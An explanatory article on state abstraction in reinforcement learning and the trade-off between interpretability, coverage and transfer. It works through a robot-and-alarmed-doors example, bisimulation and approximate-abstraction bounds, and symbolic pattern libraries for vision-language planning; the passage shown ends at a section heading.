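# Human-interpretable abstractions and transfer in learned decision systems: the trade-off between interpretability and coverage

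## Background: decisions, abstractions and what it means to cover a situation

A learned decision system is a computer program, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, that chooses its actions by a rule learned from experience. In most current systems, the rule is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, where people can't read it directly. Some researchers instead have the system store what it learns as short descriptions in named terms, such as "if there is a closed door ahead and a key in hand, open the door". People can read this description, and because it doesn't refer to a particular door, a robot can apply it to doors it hasn't encountered before. Both advantages come from omitting details, but sometimes an omitted detail, such as the door's colour or what lies behind it, affects which action is right.

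### States, actions and rewards

Much of the work on such systems belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work well. A *state* is the situation the program is in, and an *action* is one of the things it can do there. In a board game, these are the position and the move (*Learning to Play*, 2026). After each action the program receives a *reward*, a number that is high when things went well and can be negative when they went badly. A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that the system uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually written as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many policies involve no chance, so one action in each state has probability 1.

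A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these parts. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it as a tuple of six items, $(S, A, R, T, \gamma, \rho_0)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $R$ gives the reward for going from one state to another by a certain action. $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state, since an action may not always work; a key can slip, for example. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one, and $\rho_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The program tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Other works list fewer items, though the difference doesn't affect what follows. *Reinforcement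 Learning* (2026) lists five, and *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) lists four and introduces the discount factor only when defining the goal.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. In the simulated world of locked rooms that Konidaris and Barto describe in *Building Portable Options* (2006), five items are enough: the room number, the robot's two coordinates in the room, whether the robot has the key, and whether the door is open. Without the item about the key, the property fails, because pressing the lock sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, depending on whether the robot picked up a key earlier.

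### One doorway, three descriptions

Suppose a robot trains in building A, where every door is grey and none has an alarm. The robot has a key that fits every door, its errands take it through closed doors, and the best action at a closed door is to open it. Its owners then send it to building B, which has a different floor plan and ten doors, all of which the key fits. Four of the doors are grey and six are painted. Three of the painted doors have an alarm, marked by a small box above the frame, and the robot should leave those three shut and go round.

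Colour and alarms never varied in building A, so the robot could not have learned from its experience there that it may ignore colour but must not ignore alarms.

When the robot faces a closed grey door in building A, its camera produces an array of pixels. An array of, say, 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values each contains 921,600 numbers. This description keeps nearly everything visible, including scratches, the light from the window and (in building B) the alarm box. Keeping so much detail is a problem because the same door produces a different array at dusk, and no single entry in the array stands for "door" or "closed".

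A second description gives the robot's position on a map and the direction it is facing as three numbers, $(x, y, \theta)$. These specify the exact place, so the robot can use them to distinguish two doors that look identical. They omit colour, alarm and even the presence of a door, so the robot must have already learned that there is a door at that spot. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019) illustrates the problem this causes. The agent learns the positions and headings from which it can interact with a door, but in a room with a different layout, the door is no longer where those numbers indicate.

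The third description is a list of relations between named objects: *closed(door)*, *in-front-of(robot, door)*, *holding(robot, key)*. It leaves out the position on the map, the light and the scratches, and it is the same in both buildings. It also leaves out the colour and the alarm, unless whoever drew up the vocabulary included words for them. Someone with a pixel image can look for the box above the frame later, but there is no way to recover the alarm from a list of relations that never had the word *alarmed*.

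Leaving position out of the description also has a drawback. James and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building whose corridors end in identical dead ends. If the robot describes its location only by its surroundings, all the dead ends look the same. When it heads back towards the centre, it arrives at a junction with a window half of the time and at one without a window the other half. Nothing in the building is random, but the action looks random because the description merges several places into one. Their remedy is to attach to each portable symbol a number identifying the dead end, which the robot has to learn afresh in every building.

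### Using a concept where it was not learned

*Transfer* means using in one task or scene what a system learned in another. The two buildings are a variation on an older example from Konidaris and Barto, in which a robot with a laser range finder has to find its way through one building after another. The robot maps each building, but the coordinates on that map are useless in the next one. The range finder's readings mean the same thing everywhere, so if the robot learns a skill such as moving to the nearest door purely in terms of those readings, it can use the skill in other buildings. Konidaris and Barto called the description in map coordinates "problem-space" and the description in range finder readings "agent-space".

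Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition that a concept must apply to a larger domain than the one in which the learner acquired it. The larger and more varied the domain of application is relative to the domain of acquisition, the wider the "transfer gap" the concept can bridge. In their example, a five-year-old called Josie goes to nursery by car with her mother and to the shops on foot with her father. From such trips she forms the concept of a journey, which includes a place of departure, movement along a path, obstacles and a destination, but not the colour of the car. When she later plays a computer game in which she must fetch a magic ring from a distant castle, she knows to look for a means of transport.

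Josie loses nothing by ignoring the colour of the car. The robot in building B would lose something by ignoring the alarm box, even though its concept of a door applies just as well beyond the place where it formed. Transfer is possible when a concept applies more widely, but that doesn't make the transferred action right.

### What an abstraction merges

A *state abstraction* treats several distinct states as the same one. It is a function $\phi: S \to S_\phi$ from the original states to a set of abstract states, and two states $s$ and $t$ merge when $\phi(s) = \phi(t)$. Abel's simplest case is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. As a grid 5 cells wide and 40 long, the hallway has 200 states. The best action is always to go forward, however far to the left or right the walker stands, so an abstraction can keep only the distance along the hallway, which leaves 40 states, without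 losing anything the walker needs.

A policy that works on abstract states has to do the same thing in all the states that $\phi$ merges. This is useful because experience in one of those states also counts for the others, but it is risky when the states require different actions. In the hallway, no two merged states require different actions. For the doors of building B, whether they do depends on the mapping.

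An abstraction is *coarser* than another if it merges everything the other merges and more, and the other is *finer*. The finest abstraction merges nothing, and the coarsest merges all states into one. Vereecken and colleagues note that this ordering is only partial, so some pairs of abstractions cannot be ranked. For example, if one abstraction of doors ignores colour and keeps the alarm, and another ignores the alarm and keeps colour, neither is coarser than the other. The first would work well for the robot in building B, while the second merges alarmed and safe doors of the same colour. An abstraction's usefulness therefore depends on which details it drops as well as how much detail it drops.

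A state abstraction sorts every state into some group. A *symbolic pattern* is more limited. It is a stored description in terms of named objects, properties and relations, together with an action or prediction. In *Thinking with Patterns* (Jian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), each pattern has a test for whether it concerns the item in question, a "gate" that checks whether the required facts about the context are present, and a prediction that counts only if the gate is satisfied. These patterns predict what is in a part of an image that the system has not yet inspected, but the same scheme can be used for actions. For the robot, the test is whether the item is a door, the gate checks that the door is closed and ahead and that the key is in hand, and the action "open it" replaces the prediction.

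The store may contain no pattern that fits. In that case, Jian and colleagues' library treats every possible value as equally likely, so it contributes no information.

### Applying, being right and being readable

A stored pattern can apply to a situation, specify the right action there, and be readable by a person. It can have any one of these properties without the others, but people often praise or criticize a pattern without saying which property they mean.

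The first two have standard measures in work on classification rules, which assign cases to categories. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) defines a rule's coverage as the share of all records that satisfy its conditions, and its precision as the share of those records that it classifies correctly. A rule that matches 200 records out of 1,000 and is right about 150 of them has a coverage of 0.2 and a precision of 0.75. For a whole store of abstractions, *coverage* is the share of situations a system meets in which at least one abstraction applies, whether or not its advice is right.

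Coverage depends on which situations a system meets. The pattern "Closed grey door ahead, key in hand: open it" covers every closed door in building A. In building B it does not apply at any painted door, even those without alarms, which the robot could open. Without "grey", the pattern would apply at all ten doors but would be wrong at the alarmed ones. Coverage on the training data does not predict either outcome.

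*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand a stored abstraction and predict what the system will do with it. Researchers can test this by asking people to make such predictions. Interpretability depends on both the description and the reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a given user and treats its formal conditions as an open question. The paper proposes three premises for users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time: each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, the output must depend only on the concepts' values, and the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can work through.

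Each premise can fail for the door pattern while the sentence still reads well. If the robot's detector counts a door that stands ajar as *closed*, the reader will expect the wrong thing. If the robot's behaviour also depends on the wallpaper, the reader will miss that. The third premise is about size. As Barbiero and colleagues remark, a rule with a thousand conditions can be well defined, yet no human could make sense of it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already concluded that rule-based systems and decision trees are not automatically interpretable. The range-finder skill of Konidaris and Barto is portable and may well be right, but a building manager could hardly check a list of laser distances.

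Two easily confused tensions follow. The first concerns how coarse a pattern is. A coarser pattern applies to more situations but can prescribe the wrong action in some of them, as the door pattern does once it leaves out colour. Vereecken and colleagues distinguish *transfer cover*, the set of states in a new task whose abstract description already occurred in the old one, from *transfer value*, the quality of the best policy that the abstraction still allows.

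The other tension is that a set of patterns small enough to read may leave many situations without an adequate pattern. Real buildings also have sliding doors, glass doors and doors that need a badge, and a list with an entry for each soon becomes too long to read. Requiring every entry to be dependable shortens the list further. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (2024) describes a method with an adjustable minimum for precision. Raising the minimum leaves fewer rules, which cover fewer cases. The method gives no explanation for cases that no rule covers, because its designers prefer that to a bad explanation. Obregon instead completes the set with a default rule that has no conditions and predicts the most common category among the remaining training cases. Every case then gets an answer, though the default answer does not depend on the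 details of the case.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, and call that trade-off an artefact of how people design models. Their claim is about what a whole model can express. Under their third premise, the list a reader can take in is still limited, so a robot with only a short list of patterns still faces the second tension.

Easing one tension tends to worsen the other. If the owners split "closed door: open it" into one pattern for doors with an alarm and one for doors without, the robot stops setting off alarms, but the list gets longer. If they merge patterns to shorten the list, a merged pattern may again lead the robot to the wrong action. The program can detect when no pattern applies, and the robot can then stop or call for help. But when the coarse pattern matches an alarmed door, the program has no sign that anything is wrong.

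## How merging situations makes knowledge transfer, and what it costs

If a robot treats two doors as the same, anything it learns at one also applies at the other, but it can no longer act differently at the two. Walsh, Li and Littman made an early case for the benefit in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, which describes identifying irrelevant information as essential to transfer. Vereecken and colleagues work out how the benefit and the drawback depend on each other. They posted their manuscript in April 2026, but the research dates from 2018 to 2021.

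### What merging takes away

Two states are equivalent when an abstraction $\phi$ merges them. Every state is equivalent to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if $s$ is equivalent to $t$ and $t$ to $u$, then $s$ is equivalent to $u$. These properties make it an equivalence relation, so each state belongs to exactly one group of equivalent states, called an equivalence class.

The program learns an abstract policy $\pi_\phi$, which chooses an action for each class. To act in an actual state, it looks up the state's class and does what the abstract policy prescribes there:

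$$\delta(a \mid s) = \pi_\phi(a \mid \phi(s))$$

Vereecken and colleagues call $\delta$ the *derived policy*. An abstraction limits which policies are possible, because the policy must treat all states in a class the same way. At each of the ten closed doors in building B, for example, the robot can either open the door or go round. Without merging, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to fix an action for every door. If the robot records only whether a door is grey or painted, there are two classes and four policies. If it records only that the door is closed, there are two policies, always open and never open.

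One abstraction has more *control granularity* than another if it allows every policy that the other allows, and possibly more. Vereecken and colleagues prove that an abstraction has more control granularity than another exactly when it is finer. Making an abstraction coarser therefore always rules out some policies. Poker programs that group hands into "buckets" are restricted in the same way, because they play every hand in a bucket alike.

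An abstraction can rule out bad policies without doing harm, so *transfer value* depends only on the best policies it still allows. One abstraction has at least as much transfer value as another if it allows some policy that does at least as well, from every starting state, as every policy the other allows. In building B, the right policy is to open seven doors and go round the three with alarms. The abstraction "alarm or no alarm" allows this policy. "Grey or painted" also has two classes but does not allow it, because only three of the six painted doors have alarms.

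A theorem links value to control. If one abstraction has strictly higher transfer value than another, the better one separates two states that the worse one merges, and some policy exploits the difference. In building B, a painted door with an alarm and a painted door without one are such a pair. The converse is false, because separating more states doesn't always help. Recording colour as well as alarms gives three classes (no grey door has an alarm) and eight policies, but the best of the eight is no better than the best policy when only alarms are recorded.

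Some coarsening therefore loses no value. Vereecken and colleagues call an abstraction a *minimal control state abstraction* if it still allows an optimal policy but would lose value if it merged anything more. For building B, "alarm or no alarm" is such an abstraction of the doors. Their formal definition is slightly too weak, because it excludes only coarser abstractions with *higher* value, and nothing can exceed the maximum, but their explanation makes the intended meaning clear.

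### From building A to building B

With two tasks, the *transfer cover* also matters. This is the set of states in the new task whose abstract descriptions already occurred in the old one. In these states, the robot can act on what it learned. In other states, the old policy specifies no action, so the robot has to learn or fall back on a default.

Every door in building A was grey and had no alarm, so how far the robot's training carries over depends on what it records about a closed door:

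| What the robot records besides "closed" | Doors covered in B | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey or painted | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Alarm or no alarm | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Colour and alarm | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The pattern "grey door: open" covers 4 of the 10 doors and is right at all 4. "Door: open" covers all 10 and is right at 7, but the other 3 set off an alarm. Which pattern is better depends on how much time the robot loses to an alarm. Suppose that opening a safe door takes one minute less than going round, that opening an alarmed door takes $m$ minutes more, and that the robot goes round whenever no pattern applies. The narrow pattern then saves 4 minutes and the broad one saves $7 - 3m$, so the two are equal at $m = 1$. At $m = 10$, the broad pattern loses 23 minutes, although it is right at more doors.

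Recording alarms and ignoring colour is the best choice in the table. It covers seven of the ten doors, all correctly, and the three alarmed doors fall outside the cover, so the robot can at least detect that it has no experience with them. Vereecken and colleagues argue, though they don't prove, that full cover and full value can't both be achieved except in trivial cases, such as when the new task is part of the old one. Usually, some states in the new task have no counterpart in the old one whose behaviour would suit them. Declaring more old and new states equivalent enlarges the cover, but doing so arbitrarily tends to reduce the value.

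If the robot learned in building A to go round walls, its owners could avoid this problem by giving alarmed doors the same abstract description as walls. The robot would then do the right thing at all ten doors, but the fact about alarms would have come from the owners' mapping, not from what the robot learned in building A.

### Free for one task, costly for another

Suppose the robot looks for the coarsest abstraction that loses no performance in building A. It will merge all closed doors, because opening them was always right there, and this abstraction will later lead it to set off three alarms. More training in building A would not have favoured the rows of the table that record alarms, because alarms never varied there and all four rows allow the best policy.

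*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) contains a small example of the same problem. An agent moves on a three-by-three grid. In environment A it earns a reward for reaching the rightmost column, and in environment B for reaching the middle one. Moving right is always optimal in A, so an abstraction that only has to support the best policy can merge all nine cells into one. That abstraction is useless in B, where the best move depends on whether the agent is left or right of the middle column. An abstraction that also has to predict *when* rewards arrive must keep the three columns separate, which lets the agent learn to solve B.

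Keeping what predicts reward is safer but also has limits. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports tests on simulated combination locks with 125 states. Dropping a digit that did not affect the reward left 25 states, and the agent learned significantly faster. Abstractions based only on the values of one lock's actions did not help with other locks, because each lock had a different best policy. Reward-predictive abstractions transferred only between locks in which the same states remained equivalent, and in one test an agent with such an abstraction did worse than an agent with none. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) points out that if the old distinctions are irrelevant to a new task, the agent has to return to the full state and learn a new representation. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*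 (2026) lists the same limitation for a method that learns from images, since its representation must change when the reward changes.

Vereecken and colleagues try to avoid this by describing states through *outcomes*, events that can affect reward in at least one of a family of tasks. In one pair of tasks, the outcomes are stepping on a green tile, which earns 10 points in both tasks, and stepping on a red tile, which loses 10 points in one task and 1 point in the other. Two states, even in different tasks, are equivalent if every possible sequence of actions leads to the same expected outcomes from both.

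The amount of merging was measured on 660 generated tasks, set on grids of six cells with up to two obstacles and one goal. The tasks had 2,544 states in total, but only 370 distinct abstract states when the description covered action sequences of up to six steps. With sequences of three steps, there were 217. This coarser description gives more overlap between tasks, but it no longer guarantees the best behaviour.

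The guarantee for the full version holds on the transfer cover when outcomes have the same weights in both tasks and a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as reacting along the way. All tasks without chance meet the second condition. In a counterexample with chance, an action leads at random to one of two states that require different next actions. An agent that checks which state it reached can earn 2 points, while any fixed plan earns 1 on average. The outcome averages are the same as in a task where no agent can earn more than 1 point.

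The robot's outcomes would have to include "alarm sounds". An alarmed door in building B would then differ from every door in building A and would no longer be in the cover. But the robot would need to predict the alarm before opening the door, and Vereecken and colleagues assume such predictions are available.

### Bisimulation, or merging without loss

There is a strict condition under which merging within a task never costs anything. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, call a relation between states a *bisimulation* if any two related states $s$ and $t$ satisfy

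$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid t,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every class $C$. Here $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to some state in $C$. The two states must therefore give the same immediate reward for each action and lead to the same classes with the same probabilities, though not necessarily to the same individual states. A policy that is optimal for the classes is then optimal for the original states.

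In the hallway of 200 cells, all cells at the same distance from the exit are bisimilar, because a step forward from any of them leads to the next distance and a step sideways leaves the distance unchanged. Bisimulation doesn't merge the 40 distances, even though the walker should go forward at all of them, because each is a different number of steps from the exit.

The rule "Closed door: open it" merges far more situations than bisimulation does. One door without an alarm may open onto a short route and another onto a long one. The robot should open both, but no bisimulation would merge them. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) found that exact state bisimulation gave no compression in three standard test worlds.

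A softer version measures *how far* two states are from being bisimilar. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, use the distance

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big( |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d(P(\cdot \mid s,a), P(\cdot \mid t,a)) \big)$$

where $W_d$ is the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. Bisimilar states have distance zero. The optimal values of any two states differ by at most $d(s,t)/(1-\gamma)$.

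Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss when a policy moves to a new task. Their tasks share a reward function but differ in how actions work, as when a car drives on a wet road instead of a dry one, and a parameter $\theta$ describes the difference. The loss is at most

$$\epsilon_R + \gamma\,(\epsilon_T + \epsilon_\theta + \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert_1)\,\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

The terms $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the largest differences in reward and in transitions between observations that the abstraction merges, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the error in estimating the old task's parameter, and $\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert_1$ is the distance between the tasks. One can estimate $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ from the training environments, but an estimate of $\epsilon_R$ from building A would not account for alarms, so the figure calculated from it would not bound the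 loss in building B.

Newer metrics compare states from any two tasks directly and give tighter transfer bounds, according to *BIFROST* (2026). But they still require direct access to the underlying state, which a robot with a camera does not have.

### What near-equality can cost

Exact equality is rare, so programs usually merge states that are merely similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, measure similarity by optimal action values. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Two states may merge only if these values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. For every state $s$ of the original task, the loss then satisfies

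$$V^*(s) - V^{\delta}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from $s$ onwards, and $V^{\delta}(s)$ is the value of following the policy $\delta$ derived from the best abstract policy.

Merging distorts each action value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The best action may be undervalued by that amount and another action overvalued by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The program may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses multiplies this by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, for a total loss of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

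The paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $0.02/0.01 = 2$, out of a maximum of 10. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is $0.02/0.0001 = 200$, which exceeds the maximum of 100 and so guarantees nothing. In general, the bound guarantees nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The further ahead a system has to look, the more alike two states must be for the bound to guarantee anything.

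Actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 in their experiments. In Taxi, a grid world in which the agent picks up and delivers passengers, values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss, although the bound allowed a loss of 16 to 20 points out of 20. Beyond 0.025, performance dropped sharply. They attribute this to the abstraction merging away something the agent needs to reach the goal, which leaves it earning nothing. In a randomly generated task with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually. These experiments show what is possible but don't provide a practical method, because the researchers used each task's solution to decide which states to merge.

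Merging by similar rewards and transitions, the approximate form of bisimulation, has a weaker guarantee because its error bound also grows with the number of states. For 200 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 3,600, which is uninformative because the maximum possible value is 10. Both bounds grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) derives error bounds for merging that also cover tasks without discounting.

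### When the past starts to matter

Merging can also make the world look less predictable than it is, as it did for the robot among identical dead ends. Vereecken and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which nothing happens by chance. It has five states, 1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. From state 1, action $a$ leads to 2a and action $b$ leads to 2b. Action $a$ then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1.

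If we merge 2a and 2b into a single state 2, the result of taking action $a$ there depends on how the agent arrived. The agent goes to state 3 with probability 1 if it arrived by action $a$, but with probability 0 if it arrived by action $b$. The reward also depends on how the agent arrived. The Markov property therefore no longer holds, because the current abstract state doesn't determine what comes next.

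Averaging over the merged states can turn the result back into an MDP. With equal weights, action $a$ in state 2 leads to state 3 half the time and earns 0.5 on average, which is false for both of the original states. Other weights give other numbers, and the abstraction doesn't determine which to use. If a program estimates the probabilities from experience, the estimates will depend on how often it chose $a$ or $b$ in state 1. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) shows that samples an agent collects through merged states may depend on one another, so proofs that assume independent samples don't carry over automatically.

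An agent could remember its previous action, which amounts to a finer abstraction, but it doesn't always need to. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) proves that for certain abstractions, ordinary planning methods still work if the agent treats the merged states as Markov. With these abstractions, the next abstract state may depend on the whole history, but the values and the best action depend only on the current abstract state.

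### Choosing how much detail to keep

Engineers who compress sound or pictures also have to decide how much detail to drop. In rate-distortion theory, the *rate* is the number of bits a compressed description retains and the *distortion* is the error it introduces. Abel had already treated state abstraction as compression in a chapter of the 2020 dissertation. Rosas extends the idea to actions and minimizes

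$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta$$

The first term is the number of bits that the abstract state $\bar S$ retains about the original state. The second is the same quantity for actions, weighted by $\lambda$. $\bar\Delta$ is the average distortion, measured by how much merged state-action pairs differ in their rewards and consequences. A small $\beta$ puts more weight on compression and gives a coarse abstraction, while a large $\beta$ gives a fine one.

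A distinction that takes more bits to record is not necessarily more useful. If the robot meets each of the ten doors equally often, recording whether a door has an alarm takes about 0.88 bits on average, because the split is three to seven. Recording whether it is grey or painted takes 0.97 bits, because the split is four to six. Yet recording the alarm prevents three mistakes, and recording the colour as well prevents no more.

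Rosas also proposes a rule for changing $\beta$ during learning. The error in the estimated values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of a learning error, which falls as the program gets better at solving the abstract problem, and an abstraction error, which remains however long the program trains. The program starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. After that point, the abstraction's lack of detail limits accuracy more than a lack of training does.

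In DoorKey, a small world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the first abstraction with optimal performance kept the equivalent of 13% of the 1,165 state-action pairs. The figures were 16% in Taxi and 32% in Four Rooms, a navigation task. Taxi needed a relatively fine abstraction before performance improved at all. These worlds are all small enough to list every state, but the method still needs a way to measure distortion in each task, and it cannot account for an alarm that was never part of the task.

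Some direct evidence suggests that dropping information helps agents in new layouts. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that trained on three random mazes and then moved to a fourth of the same size. Agents with a tight limit on the information they could use reached near-optimal reward about twice as fast as agents with no limit, while a loose limit made almost no difference.

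### Skills that take over the details

The choices available to a system also affect how coarse its description of a situation can be. Someone who plans a drive to the shops turn by turn needs to know which lane the car is in. If "drive to the shops" is a single choice, a rough position in the city is enough, and the driver deals with lanes on the way. Huang and colleagues use this example to introduce their extension of bisimulation from single actions to *skills*, which are policies that run for several steps and then stop.

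Their definition treats two situations as equivalent if the same skills are available in both and each skill earns the same expected reward and leads to the same classes with the same discounted probabilities. The planner can ignore states that a skill merely passes through. Huang and colleagues prove that if one replaces a set of skills with combinations of a fixed number of them, the coarsest loss-free abstraction stays the same or becomes coarser. "Loss-free" here means only that planning yields the best policy that chooses among the given skills, so if every available skill handles doors badly, that policy will too.

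The researchers tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with skills lasting 5, 10, 16 or 20 steps. As they reduced the information that the planner's state could hold, success fell first with the shortest skills and last with the longest. In one comparison, states for 20-step skills carried 56 bits and states for 5-step skills carried 121. A separate network still recovered the robot's position more accurately from the 56-bit states, explaining 98% of the variance, compared with 90% from the 121-bit states. With longer skills, the planner's state kept the position and dropped joint angles and velocities. The theorem requires the longer skills to be combinations of the shorter ones, but the researchers trained each model separately, so this condition may not have held.

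The network that carries out a skill still receives the full observation, including the joint angles. Similarly, a planner for the robot in building B could work with "go to the lift" and ignore doors, provided the skill itself reacts to alarms. A person reading the plan would then find nothing about alarms, and would have to examine the skill to learn what the robot does at an alarmed door.

### Readability has no term in the equations

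None of these measures depends on whether a person can understand the abstraction. Abel requires a good abstraction to preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and make planning or learning faster. An abstraction can meet all three requirements even if no one could describe the classes into which it groups situations.

Coarseness is a poor measure of readability. An abstraction that splits ten doors into an arbitrary list of seven and the remaining three has two classes, so it is as coarse as "alarm or no alarm". Vereecken and colleagues count two abstractions as essentially the same if they group the states identically, whatever they call the groups, but to a person "closed door" and "class 17" are very different labels. The abstraction that reduced their 2,544 states to 370 is well suited to transfer but practically unreadable, because it described each state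 by 5,460 numbers, one for each sequence of up to six actions.

Rosas comes closest to testing readability, in a simulated ring of computers that fail and need restarting. The learned abstract states shared about one bit of information with the number of failed machines, and slightly more with the pattern of failures among neighbours. Rosas calls such features human-readable, but the test measured only their statistical association with the abstract states. No person tried to use the abstraction to predict which machine the program would restart.

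## How symbolic patterns are extracted, stored and matched to a new scene

Some designers avoid unreadable classes by fixing a vocabulary of objects, properties and relations in advance and requiring the system to store everything in those terms. The system turns each scene into a list of facts, finds facts that keep occurring together, stores each combination with the conditions under which it holds, and checks later scenes for those conditions. Agents built on language models can also write their lessons as ordinary sentences, but a program can check a list of facts against a scene more mechanically than it can check a sentence.

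In May 2026, Jian and colleagues described a system that plans from pictures using a library of symbolic patterns. The patterns are extracted, stored and matched to new scenes, so the system doesn't have to look at everything.

### From a picture to a list of facts

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can misread a picture with hundreds of parts even when they can name each part on its own. The system therefore uses a program to cut out one small region at a time, and the model names what is in it. Each answer becomes a fact, such as "row 3, column 7: hole", and an ordinary planning program then works out the moves from these facts.

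Jian and colleagues tested this in three environments. In FrozenLake, the task is to find the shortest safe path through a grid of 16 by 16 cells, some of which have holes. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player collects wood, stone and ore on a map of 64 by 64 cells to make tools. In CubeBench, the system has to identify the colours of the 54 stickers on a scrambled Rubik's Cube.

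Every look takes time and money, so in the grid worlds the program looks only where the planner needs information. In FrozenLake, it assumes all unseen cells are safe, plans the shortest path, and checks the cells along it in order. If it finds a hole, it plans another path. In Crafter, it works outwards from the edge of the area it has explored.

The designers described much of the scene themselves. They specified in advance where each cell or sticker is and what it might contain, and the experiments use worlds without chance events. A robot with a camera would first have to find the doors and decide which words apply to them. Some systems learn this step with a concept bottleneck, a model layer that reduces the input to named concepts.

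### The parts of a pattern

Each pattern has a test, a gate and a prediction, which take a different form in each world. In Crafter, a pattern is a cross of five cells. The test checks whether the middle cell is the kind the pattern can predict, the gate compares its four neighbours with the stored ones, and the prediction is what the middle cell contains. For example, a pattern might predict coal wherever there is stone on all four sides.

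For the cube, each pattern predicts the colour of one sticker on a corner from the corner's other two stickers, so each corner description yields three patterns. In FrozenLake, the model proposes tiles of 4 by 4 cells, and the program splits each tile into 16 patterns, each predicting one cell from the other 15.

The planner acts on the map that these patterns help fill in. A wrong pattern can lead to a wrong action because the planner cannot distinguish false facts from true ones.

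### A vote among patterns

Several patterns may match the same unseen cell and disagree about it. The program gives each pattern $i$ a weight $w_i$ and calculates the probability of each possible value $v$ as a weighted average over the patterns whose test and gate are satisfied:

$$p(v) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i(v)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $q_i(v)$ is 0.999 for the value that pattern $i$ predicts. The other possible values share the remaining 0.001.

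Suppose a FrozenLake cell is either safe or a hole. Two patterns with weights 6 and 3 predict a hole, and a third with weight 1 predicts that the cell is safe. Then

$$p(\text{hole}) = \frac{6 \times 0.999 + 3 \times 0.999 + 1 \times 0.001}{10} = 0.899$$

The program fills in a cell's value without looking only if the value's probability reaches a threshold, 0.99 in FrozenLake. In this case the probability is too low, so the program leaves the cell open and will look if the planner needs the value. If the third pattern's weight were 0.05 instead of 1, the probability would be 0.993 and the program would record a hole. For a value to be filled in, the patterns that disagree with it can hold at most about 0.9% of the total weight. If the program later looks at the cell, the observed value replaces the guess.

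The weights matter only relative to one another. If the third pattern is the only one that matches, its weight cancels out of the formula, and the probability of "safe" is 0.999 whether the weight is 1 or 0.05. The program therefore relies fully on a pattern with a poor record when no other pattern matches.

In Crafter, Jian and colleagues set the threshold to 1.00. No probability can exceed 0.999, so the program never fills in a cell and uses the vote only to decide where to look first. When the player needs iron, for instance, the program looks at the cell where iron is most probable. A wrong pattern can waste a look, but it can't add false information to the map.

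### Proposing patterns and adjusting their weights

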